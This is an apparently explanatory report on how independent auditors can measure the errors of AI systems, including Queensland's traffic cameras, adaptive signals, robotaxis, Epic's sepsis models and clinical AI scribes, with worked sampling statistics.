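- The supplier describes the training data and hands over its full test results, including the failures.
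- The supplier secures the same rights from any company whose model it builds on, or lists before signing what it can't obtain.
- The supplier investigates faults in the records by a fixed deadline.
- Auditors may publish the error rates they find, and say what access they had.

A small town buying a standard product is unlikely to get all of this, especially from the large company whose model the product uses. Public bodies that buy together, or agree on the same terms, have a better chance.

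Suppliers' main objection is that disclosure would give away their trade secrets. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that its methods were "our edge". Another feared that anything it wrote to a government could reach a competitor through a freedom-of-information request, which particularly worries small companies without legal staff. These objections are reasonable when technical details would be published, but weaker when only an auditor bound to secrecy would see them. Casper and colleagues point out that financial auditors already see sensitive company information under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. For the contract to work, the agency has to make sure that freedom-of-information law protects what the supplier hands over. Disclosing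 a product's error rate on the agency's own cases would reveal very little about how the supplier built it.

The security objection is that someone could steal or leak the model and criminals could then misuse it. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the supplier's premises, just as international nuclear inspectors work on site. Alternatively, the supplier can let them run tests remotely while the model stays on its own servers. Casper and colleagues concede that remote access is still hard to design, because some results that look harmless could let a skilled person reconstruct parts of the model. They therefore suggest a procedure for suppliers to challenge a particular request and have someone else decide.

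When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about code, which reveals little about how a neural network will behave. But auditors who ask for full access also want the model's parameters, its training data and the developer's own test results, and they can still test inputs and outputs when they have these.

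When an auditor's access is confidential, the public can't check the evidence. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work if the agency keeps the records and the contract allows it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers don't mistake a review of the supplier's documents for a test of its system.

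## Measuring errors in traffic cameras, signals and driverless cars

An auditor with a system's records can estimate how often it is wrong. Traffic cameras are the easiest case, because a photograph usually shows whether the driver was holding a phone. Traffic signals are harder, because no single green light is right or wrong. With driverless cars, the worst errors are so rare that an auditor may not be able to estimate how common they are, even with records from a huge number of miles.

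### Queensland's cameras in numbers

In 2024 the software behind Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras made 208.4 million assessments, or about 570,000 a day, from nine portable cameras and 12 fixed lanes. According to the Queensland Audit Office, it flagged 2.7 million of them for the supplier's staff to check. The staff passed 137,000 to the state revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines.

The software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt, so the 208.4 million assessments cover a smaller number of passing vehicles. The 114,000 includes fines that the office later withdrew, and the audit gives no separate figure for them.

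The table shows where the cases ended up. Each of the first three counts is the number of cases at one stage minus the number at the next. The information about what happened to the images comes from the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), written by the consultancy IIS Partners.

| Where the case ended | Cases in 2024 | What happened to the images | Error to look for |
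|---|---|---|---|
| The software did not flag it | 205.7 million | The camera deleted them | Missed offence |
| The supplier's staff rejected it | About 2.56 million | The supplier deleted them after a short period | Missed offence |
| The revenue office rejected it | About 23,000 | The office kept them | Missed offence |
| The revenue office issued a fine | 114,000 | The office kept them | Wrong fine |

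The supplier's staff rejected about 95 percent of what the software flagged. The software may be deliberately set to flag anything faintly suspicious, so that it misses fewer offences and people remove the mistakes. The audit office saw the large number of reviews as a safeguard while the software's accuracy improves.

The drawback is that the system depends heavily on its reviewers. Only one flag in 24 led to a fine, so careless approval could lead to many wrongful fines. Whether the reviewers stay attentive needs to be tested separately. The revenue office then rejected 17 percent of the cases that the supplier's staff had passed. Some of those rejections may have been for reasons unrelated to the photograph, such as a driver's medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt.

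These percentages show how often people at one stage disagreed with the stage before. They are not error rates for fines, because a fine can be wrong even if everyone agreed on it.

### What the audit found

The auditors found several controls. The supplier's contract sets accuracy targets, which the department reviews with the supplier every quarter. Software crops the images to hide irrelevant details from the supplier's staff. An oversight board meets regularly, and anyone who gets a fine can contest it in court. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Tony Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told a committee that the department checks the software weekly and uses the results to improve the model.

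Since September 2024, state policy had required a full ethical risk assessment, a structured review of matters such as fairness, reliability and people's ability to challenge a decision. The cameras were installed before the policy, in July 2021, and fines began that November. The department had relied mainly on privacy assessments, which covered some of the same issues, including discrimination. A year after the policy took effect, it still hadn't done the full assessment and had no inventory of its AI systems. The audit office concluded that the department was "not effectively identifying and managing aspects of ethical risks" in the camera system.

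The audit was about managing risk, not whether the system itself was ethical. Rachel Vagg, the Auditor-General, told the committee that she had not looked at the code. Her staff did analyse the department's calculation of the software's accuracy, but the only figures published under the heading "accuracy" are the four counts above.

An older gap matters more to a driver who is wrongly fined. In 2022 IIS Partners recommended that the department study the accuracy of its reviewers' decisions over time and report the camera programme's results to the public. By May 2024 the department had quality checks on the decisions but had not done the long-term study or published a specific report on results. Its last evaluation of its traffic cameras covered 2018–19, before the cameras in this programme existed.

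The department accepted the audit's recommendations. It promised to assess the cameras' ethical risks by 31 December 2025, although the accompanying timetable gave the second quarter of 2026. It expected to finish improving its oversight of AI, including a full view of its own systems, in early 2027. WhichCar reported that the transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, defended the existing safeguards. The department was also adding cameras, and iTnews reported that it had already signed a A$27.4 million contract extension with Acusensus, the supplier, in December 2024.

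Follow-up depends largely on the department's own reporting. The Queensland Audit Office periodically asks agencies to assess their progress. Its *2025 status of Auditor-General's recommendations* covers 362 recommendations to 79 bodies, but only from reports up to 2023–24, so it does not include the more recent camera audit. Vagg suggested that the committee might want to hear from the agencies directly. Even a completed ethical risk assessment would not measure how many of the fines were wrong.

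### How many fines to check

An auditor could find out by drawing a random sample of fines and having people judge the photographs afresh. The auditor should mix in some rejected cases, so that the judges can't assume that every photograph led to a fine.

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 fines this way and finds no errors. (This example and the ones that follow are hypothetical.) Some of the 114,000 fines could still be wrong, because the sample may have missed them by chance. The auditor needs to work out how many wrong fines there could be before a clean sample would be surprising.

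If a share *p* of all fines is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen fine is right is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Auditors commonly treat anything with less than a 5 percent chance as too unlikely to accept, so they look for the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

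*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an auditor finds no errors in *n* random cases, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a random check of 1,000 fines finds no errors, the limit is 0.3 percent, so up to about 340 of the 114,000 fines could still be wrong.

If the auditor finds one error in the sample, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which means up to 540 wrong fines. If the auditor finds two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*, or up to 720 wrong fines.

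To show that fewer than ten fines in the whole year were wrong, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 fines and find no errors. (The simple rule gives a slightly higher number because it ignores how large the sample is relative to the total.) At one minute per photograph, this would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of work. WhichCar put the revenue from the 2024 fines at more than A$137 million, so cost is not a good reason to skip the check.

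The arithmetic works only if the auditor picks fines at random, rather than using those that drivers have complained about or the first 1,000 of January. Queensland moves its portable cameras around, and one with a bad view might produce most of the year's errors in a single week. A random sample from the whole year might include fines from that week, but a sample of 1,000 could easily miss them. If the auditor wants a figure for each camera, they need a separate random sample from each one.

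The judges also have to be able to recognise an error, and some errors don't show in a photograph. James Lister, who chaired the parliamentary committee, said drivers in his constituency had come to him after the seatbelt cameras were introduced. They kept doctors' letters in their cars explaining why they could not wear a seatbelt, and police officers had always accepted these. The state now required a new form, and the drivers were fined. The software had read the photographs correctly. Whether the fines count as errors depends on whether the auditor is testing the software, the department's rules or the whole process, and the auditor has to decide that before looking at the first case.

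### Finding the offences the cameras miss

The same rule gives much weaker assurance about the photographs that the software did not flag. If an auditor checks 3,000 unflagged assessments and finds no offence, the limit is 0.1 percent of 205.7 million, or about 206,000 missed offences, which is nearly twice the number of fines. If the auditor checks 300,000 and finds none, the limit is still about 2,060. These examples are also hypothetical, and a real sample of that size would probably turn up some missed offences.

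The auditor first needs photographs to check, but the cameras delete the unflagged ones, as state law provides. An auditor would have to arrange in advance for the cameras to keep a random sample, which might require a change in the law. Keeping about one assessment in 700 would yield 300,000 over a year.

There is a good privacy argument for deleting the images, because the cameras photograph the insides of cars whose occupants nobody suspects of anything. IIS Partners warned against keeping even the revenue office's rejected images indefinitely, because a large store would tempt people to misuse it. In one earlier case, someone inside the office had viewed and disclosed camera images without permission. An auditor could reduce the risk by cropping the sampled images, judging them within days and then deleting them, but a second auditor could not then repeat the work. A locked archive with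 a fixed deletion date seems a reasonable compromise.

With legal permission, the auditor could also stage offences by sending drivers holding dummy phones past the cameras and counting how many the system catches. If it catches all of 300, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the share it misses. With roughly 114,000 offences caught, a 1 percent miss rate would mean about 1,150 missed, which is a tighter limit than the one from 300,000 random photographs. Staging needs a far smaller sample because every staged pass contains an offence, while almost none of the random photographs do.

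The weakness is that volunteers don't behave like real offenders. They may hold the phone in plain view on a bright morning, while a real driver would keep it below the steering wheel at night. The auditor would need to vary the position, light, weather and type of vehicle, and could still leave out the one combination the software misses. A modest random sample of real photographs is a useful check for such gaps. If the software gives each photograph a score, the auditor can draw more of the sample from those just below the threshold for flagging, where misses are most likely, and correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the total.

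### Who bears the cost of each error

People who are wrongly fined usually want the mistake found. In 2026–27 the penalty for a phone offence is A$1,295 and four demerit points, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, and the same penalty applies for each person in the vehicle without a seatbelt. The driver receives a copy of the image and can ask for a review. Some mistakes are obvious from the image, as in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026).

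Auditors still can't work out from complaints how common wrong fines are, because some innocent people pay to avoid the trouble of a court case and some guilty people complain. In Western Australia, where four fixed cameras were due to start producing fines on 1 December 2026, the Seatbelt Advocacy Group accused the technology of penalising innocent drivers. The title of 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) comes from the group's comparison of the technology to Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme that wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of Australians. The accusation is a reason to check the fines, but it doesn't show how many are wrong. A count of withdrawn fines, with the reason for each, would be more useful, and the revenue office could presumably produce one from its own files.

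Nobody complains about a missed offence, because the driver is either unaware of it or relieved. The people put at risk are passengers and anyone the driver might hit next time. Road-safety officials and the supplier, which sells the cameras as a way of saving lives, both have reason to care about missed offences. Acusensus' *Continuing Our Collaborative Work in Queensland to Change Behaviours and Save Lives* (2026) reports about 15 fewer deaths a year among people not wearing seatbelts since enforcement began, measured over the last two years. The supplier's comparison with earlier years can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes, such as higher fines or more police patrols.

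An auditor who can study only one kind of error should study wrong fines, because the state itself is punishing the people wrongly fined, while one more missed offence hardly changes a driver's expectation of being caught. A pattern of misses is more serious. If the software missed offences in the high cabs of trucks, for example, truck drivers would eventually work that out, and the cameras would stop deterring some of the drivers who can do the most harm. A pattern in the wrong fines would be worse still, and finding one requires comparing error rates between groups of drivers.

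### Testing adaptive traffic signals

An adaptive traffic signal uses detectors to estimate how many vehicles are waiting, and software decides how long each direction gets a green light. An auditor can measure how long everybody waits with the system on and with it off. The auditor can't mark each timing decision right or wrong, because a longer green for the main road makes somebody else wait longer, and the right choice depends on whose waiting time matters more.

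Comparing only the months before and after installation is risky. Roadworks may have finished in between, or schools may have closed for the summer. Cities also tend to buy such systems when traffic has been unusually bad, and it would often have improved somewhat anyway.

Switching the system on and off repeatedly avoids most of these problems. The auditor could group 24 weeks into 12 pairs and toss a coin to decide which week of each pair uses the adaptive system and which uses ordinary fixed timings. If the system made no difference to pedestrians, they would wait longer in the adaptive week in about half of the pairs. The chance of them waiting longer in the adaptive week in ten or more pairs would be below 2 percent, so that result would be good evidence that the system makes pedestrians wait longer.

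The fixed timings used for comparison must be good. If engineers last adjusted them ten years ago, almost any new timing would look like an improvement, and the city could have gotten much of the benefit by paying an engineer for a few days. The auditor should also ignore the first day or so after each switch between timings, while traffic settles, and measure nearby junctions, because speeding up one junction may just send its queue to the next one sooner.

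The measurements should come from equipment that the supplier doesn't control. Bus companies already know where their buses are, and travel times from drivers' phones can show delays on side streets. Pedestrians are easy to overlook because many detectors count only vehicles. A person or a separate camera has to time their wait from when they reach the kerb, because a record that starts with a button press leaves out anyone who didn't press it.

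The table shows why measuring all of these groups is necessary. The numbers are invented and describe one busy hour at one junction.

| Group | People | Average wait, system off | Average wait, system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the main road | 1,800 | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Drivers on side streets | 300 | 45 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Bus passengers | 600 | 40 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Pedestrians | 500 | 35 seconds | 55 seconds |
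| Everyone | 3,200 | 39.7 seconds | 39.4 seconds |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a 25 percent cut in delay on the main road, even though the average person at the junction would save only about a quarter of a second and pedestrians would lose 20 seconds. A city might still want the system, perhaps because the main road carries ambulances. Elected officials should make that decision, and the auditor's job is to make sure they see every row of the table.

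Suppliers' figures rarely come in this form. Google has said that its Green Light project, which suggests new signal timings to city engineers, could reduce stops by up to 30 percent. That figure is the best result rather than the usual one, and it counts stops by cars without measuring the effect on pedestrians.

An older evaluation from Virginia is more informative. Michael Fontaine and colleagues, working for the state's transport research body, studied an adaptive system on 13 stretches of road and published their results in 2015. Traffic on the main roads generally moved better, unless the road was already overloaded or flowing well. Delays on side streets often increased, though total delay usually fell. Crashes at junctions fell by 17 percent. The researchers were independent of the supplier but not of the state transport department that had bought the system. They compared the roads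 before and after the system was installed, so other changes on those roads could account for part of the improvement.

An on-off trial would be of little use for measuring an effect on crashes. If the junctions in the trial normally have 20 crashes a year between them, 24 weeks will produce about nine, with four or five under each setting. With so few crashes, chance variation would hide any plausible effect. The auditor has to combine results from many junctions over several years, or count something more frequent that tends to precede crashes, such as drivers running red lights or braking hard.

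### Driverless cars and very rare harms

With driverless cars, a large enough sample can take years to collect. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US. If each mile counts as a case, the rule of three gives three divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

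Even that would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the percentage uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has now reached, or very nearly reached, the first of these distances. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

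A distance of 270 million miles is still too short to show much about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, so one death more or less would greatly change the comparison. Even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of RAND's test.

Injury crashes are far more common, so luck is a much smaller problem. The main doubt is about the human crash rate, because people drive on different roads and at different hours from robotaxis, and they don't report all their minor crashes to the police. A company that chooses how to correct for these problems can choose in its own favour. But Waymo would have to have overestimated the human crash rate more than fivefold to erase an 82 percent advantage, and reasonable disagreements about method seem unlikely to produce an error that large. The evidence that its cars are involved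 in fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore strong, even though the company produced it.

The average can still hide a dangerous fault. The cars might handle 270 million ordinary miles well but behave badly around stopped school buses, which they meet only occasionally. Crash statistics also leave out harms without a collision, such as a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo's software changed over the period, so some of those miles come from versions no longer in use. A regulator assessing the current version would have fewer miles to go on, and would need results for particular situations as well as the overall rate.

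Regulators can check companies' crash reports more easily than their mileage. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars. It can compare those reports with police records and demand more information when it investigates a possible defect. But the reporting order does not require companies to say how many miles their cars have driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without that number.

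An independent auditor could check both the crash count and the mileage with the method that works for AI inventories. The auditor would gather police reports and insurance claims that mention the company's cars and look for each crash in the company's data. The auditor would then pick cars and days at random and recount the miles from the original logs. The company would have to hand over those logs, including the ones from days when nothing seemed to go wrong.

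## Auditing systems that read and write health records

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so an auditor can compare a prediction tool's past warnings with the illnesses that followed. The comparison works only if the records are right, including those that AI now writes.

### Testing a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, in four steps:

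1. Fix the outcome. The researchers counted a hospital stay as sepsis if it met the US public-health agency's criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of one another.
2. Take past patients. They used 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.
3. Compare the alerts with what happened. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.
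4. Ask whether the alert came early enough to help. They ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened, and checked which patients had received antibiotics in good time.

The third step gives the same kind of table as for traffic cameras. Some cells can be calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
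| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33 percent. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model looked even worse in the fourth step, because only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics. The other 660 had received them, so the alert probably added little.

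Epic had reported much better results than the researchers found. Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the researchers found 0.63.

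Epic's calculations were correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise and when.

Michigan was only one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the same version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83.

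### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version is trained on each hospital's own data and predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a published clinical definition that combines a suspected infection with signs of organ failure. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have helped it predict sepsis that a doctor already suspected.

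Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the first version ran silently. The second version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. For each health system, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

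| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Typical warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
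| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The time between the model's warning and clinicians' action is the more useful measure, because doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal definition. The patients left out met the definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores that early, so at Michigan the model gave no usable warning for nearly a third of sepsis cases, which the AUC does not reflect.

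The table also counts an alert as correct if sepsis began at any later point in the visit, even days afterwards, but a nurse usually needs to know about the next few hours. When the researchers graded every score separately, they found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

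The researchers found no sign that the model was less accurate for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. They did not test whether the model saved lives. Their test could also miss the same cases as the model, because both used Sepsis-3, and the researchers identified suspected infections by looking for orders for cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the researchers counted that patient as healthy. An auditor could look for such cases by asking doctors to read a random sample of complete records without seeing the model's scores.

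### Why each hospital needs its own test

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

Even a model that detects sepsis equally well everywhere will produce a larger share of false alarms where sepsis is rarer. Suppose it catches 60 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. In a hospital where 7 percent of patients develop sepsis, it would produce 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 31 percent of the alerts would be right. Where only 2 percent develop it, there would be 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11 percent would be right.

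Many US hospitals use predictive models without testing their accuracy on the hospital's own data. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 61 percent of hospitals using such models had done this test, and 44 percent had checked the models for bias.

A test result also goes out of date through drift, which is a change in the data a system receives. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients and was causing spurious alerts, even though the software was the same as before the pandemic. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in 2021. New laboratory equipment or a change in how staff code diagnoses can also cause drift.

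A hospital can watch for drift with little effort by plotting the share of patients who trigger an alert each week, without having to establish which of them had sepsis. A sudden jump may only mean that sepsis has become more common, but it is a good reason to repeat the full test. Hospitals should also repeat the test for each new version. They upgrade at different times. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

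### When cost stands in for need

A model can predict its target accurately and still select the wrong patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied commercial software that a large US hospital used to choose patients for an extra-care programme, which offered services such as help from dedicated nurses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

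The software would have passed an audit that compared predicted costs with actual ones, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the researchers also had the patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with how ill people were. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

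The software did not use race as an input. The difference arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on each Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care, and the software treated low spending as a sign of good health. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18 percent to 47 percent. When they worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, the disparity in chronic conditions fell by 84 percent.

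An auditor therefore has to ask what a tool is for before measuring its accuracy, and needs evidence about that purpose from something other than the outcome the tool was trained to predict. Here, that evidence was blood tests and diagnoses. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar fault, because it was trained to predict how doctors reacted to the illness.

### Comparing notes with recordings

The best evidence for auditing a tool that drafts notes is a recording of the appointment. Clinicians listen to it, list the facts a good note should contain, and mark each one as correct, wrong or missing in the draft. They then check the draft line by line for statements that have no basis in the recording. Two people should do this separately, because their disagreements show how much the result depends on judgement. Finally, they rate how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

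Severity matters because a simple count gives every error the same weight. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) compares an AI scribe's record of simulated medication histories with a human's. The AI scribe made errors on 46 of 2,160 items, about 2 percent, of which 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions. Nine of the wrong entries were incorrect dates of birth, and another recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

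Error rates also depend on the unit the auditor counts. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), an inspection of the US veterans' health service, cites a 2025 study of AI-written notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues. They found hallucinations, or invented content, in 1.5 percent of sentences and rated 44 percent of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The notes also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major.

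An invention rate of 1.5 percent sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.5 percent chance of containing an invention, the chance that the whole note has none is 0.985³⁰, or about 64 percent. The other 36 percent of notes would contain at least one. (The real share is probably lower, because inventions tend to cluster in bad notes.)

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) found invented information in 11.5 percent of 356 draft notes at the University of California, Davis. Another 9.3 percent misreported or misattributed something from the conversation, and 18 percent left out information the doctor would have included. Nineteen notes, or 5.3 percent, had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another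 added an instruction to start taking aspirin.

Even a random sample of only 356 notes would leave a plausible range of 3 to 8 percent for the true rate of serious errors. This sample wasn't random, because the 31 doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. They also judged the notes from memory, usually a few hours after the appointment. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark won't notice that it is missing from the note, so the study may undercount omissions.

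In the supplier's data, doctors left 15 percent of 960 notes unedited. They weren't necessarily careless, since they found no fault in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. Determining whether they have automation bias requires a separate test.

A buyer can also test the tools and then give the results too little weight. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes on two simulated appointments and asked medical professionals to judge the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes errors from all 20 approved systems. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the appointments. Accuracy counted for 4 percent of a supplier's score, compared with 30 percent for a presence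 in Ontario, and a supplier could get zero for accuracy and still win approval.

Two appointments are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes. But the suppliers generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, so the test may well have made their systems look better than they were. Will Falk, a consultant, objected that better systems had appeared since the tests, as Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported. That is a good reason to repeat the tests on current versions. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). His defence depends on doctors reading the notes carefully, and the software did not require them to confirm that they had done so.

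*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) argues that independent checks are difficult because the models are proprietary, but comparing a note with a recording requires no access to the model. A fair audit should also compare notes written by people with recordings. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) points out that existing intensive care records are also prone to errors, especially omissions.

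### Chat tools in the veterans' health service

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and allows them to enter patient information. The inspector general examined 135 prompts that VA staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. Nobody could measure how widely staff used the tools in clinical work. The inspector general's team also used Copilot Chat to help review its evidence.

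The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool built to draft notes. It had classed the tool as "high-impact", which meant testing it before launch and monitoring it afterwards. It had not given the chat tools that classification, although staff used them for much the same work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

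The health service's safety-reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and patients' records did not mark text written by a chat tool. Someone reporting a wrong dose might not have known that AI was involved. The inspectors also did not measure how often the tools made mistakes.

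The VA Office of Inspector General had already published an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. The VA's patient-safety centre then planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The health service has also promised rules, testing and monitoring for clinical use of the chat tools, with a target date of April 2027.

### When an error becomes part of the record

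Suppose an AI scribe wrongly writes that a patient has diabetes, and the doctor overlooks the sentence. The next doctor reads it as a fact. A language model includes it in a summary of the patient's history, and a prediction tool may use it to calculate a risk score. An auditor then compares the summary with the record, finds diabetes in both, and marks the summary as correct, so the later tools do better in the audit when they reproduce the error faithfully.

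AI scribes can also copy people's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), a study of simulated appointments, one scribe copied 11 of 20 interpreting errors into its notes and another copied 12. In ten of the 20 errors, the interpreter had misreported the patient's words. One scribe copied eight of those and the other copied all ten. An auditor who understood only the interpreter's version would have passed those notes, so finding the errors takes someone who speaks the patient's language.

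Prediction tools can distort health records even when they don't write to them. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, and those orders count towards the definition of sepsis that researchers use to grade the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy in their study, but they were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version was introduced. A cleaner method is to run a model silently for a few months before staff see any alerts, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off.

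Auditors need evidence from outside the written notes, because the notes may contain the AI's own mistakes. For the supposed diabetic, this could be a blood-sugar test, the pharmacy's list of medicines or a conversation with the patient. Hospitals can help by labelling AI-written text and keeping the original draft with the doctor's final version. With the patients' consent, they should also keep a random sample of recordings until an auditor has checked it, as Queensland could do with its unflagged photographs.

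### Access to patients' records

US privacy law lets a government oversight agency obtain medical records without patients' consent when it needs them for its legal duties. Independent researchers usually need consent or a waiver from an ethics board.

Anonymising health records can remove information that auditors need. One standard US method removes names and reduces every date to its year, so an auditor could not tell whether an alert came two hours before sepsis or two days after it. US law lets researchers receive a version with dates if they sign an agreement on how they will use it. Recordings are harder to anonymise because a patient's voice or story can identify them.

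Auditors can often avoid taking copies of the data. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the analysis separately at each health system and combined only the results, so the health systems shared no patient data with each other. In England, researchers who use a system called OpenSAFELY write their programs with dummy data. The system runs the programs on real patients' records inside a secure environment, and the researchers receive only the checked results.

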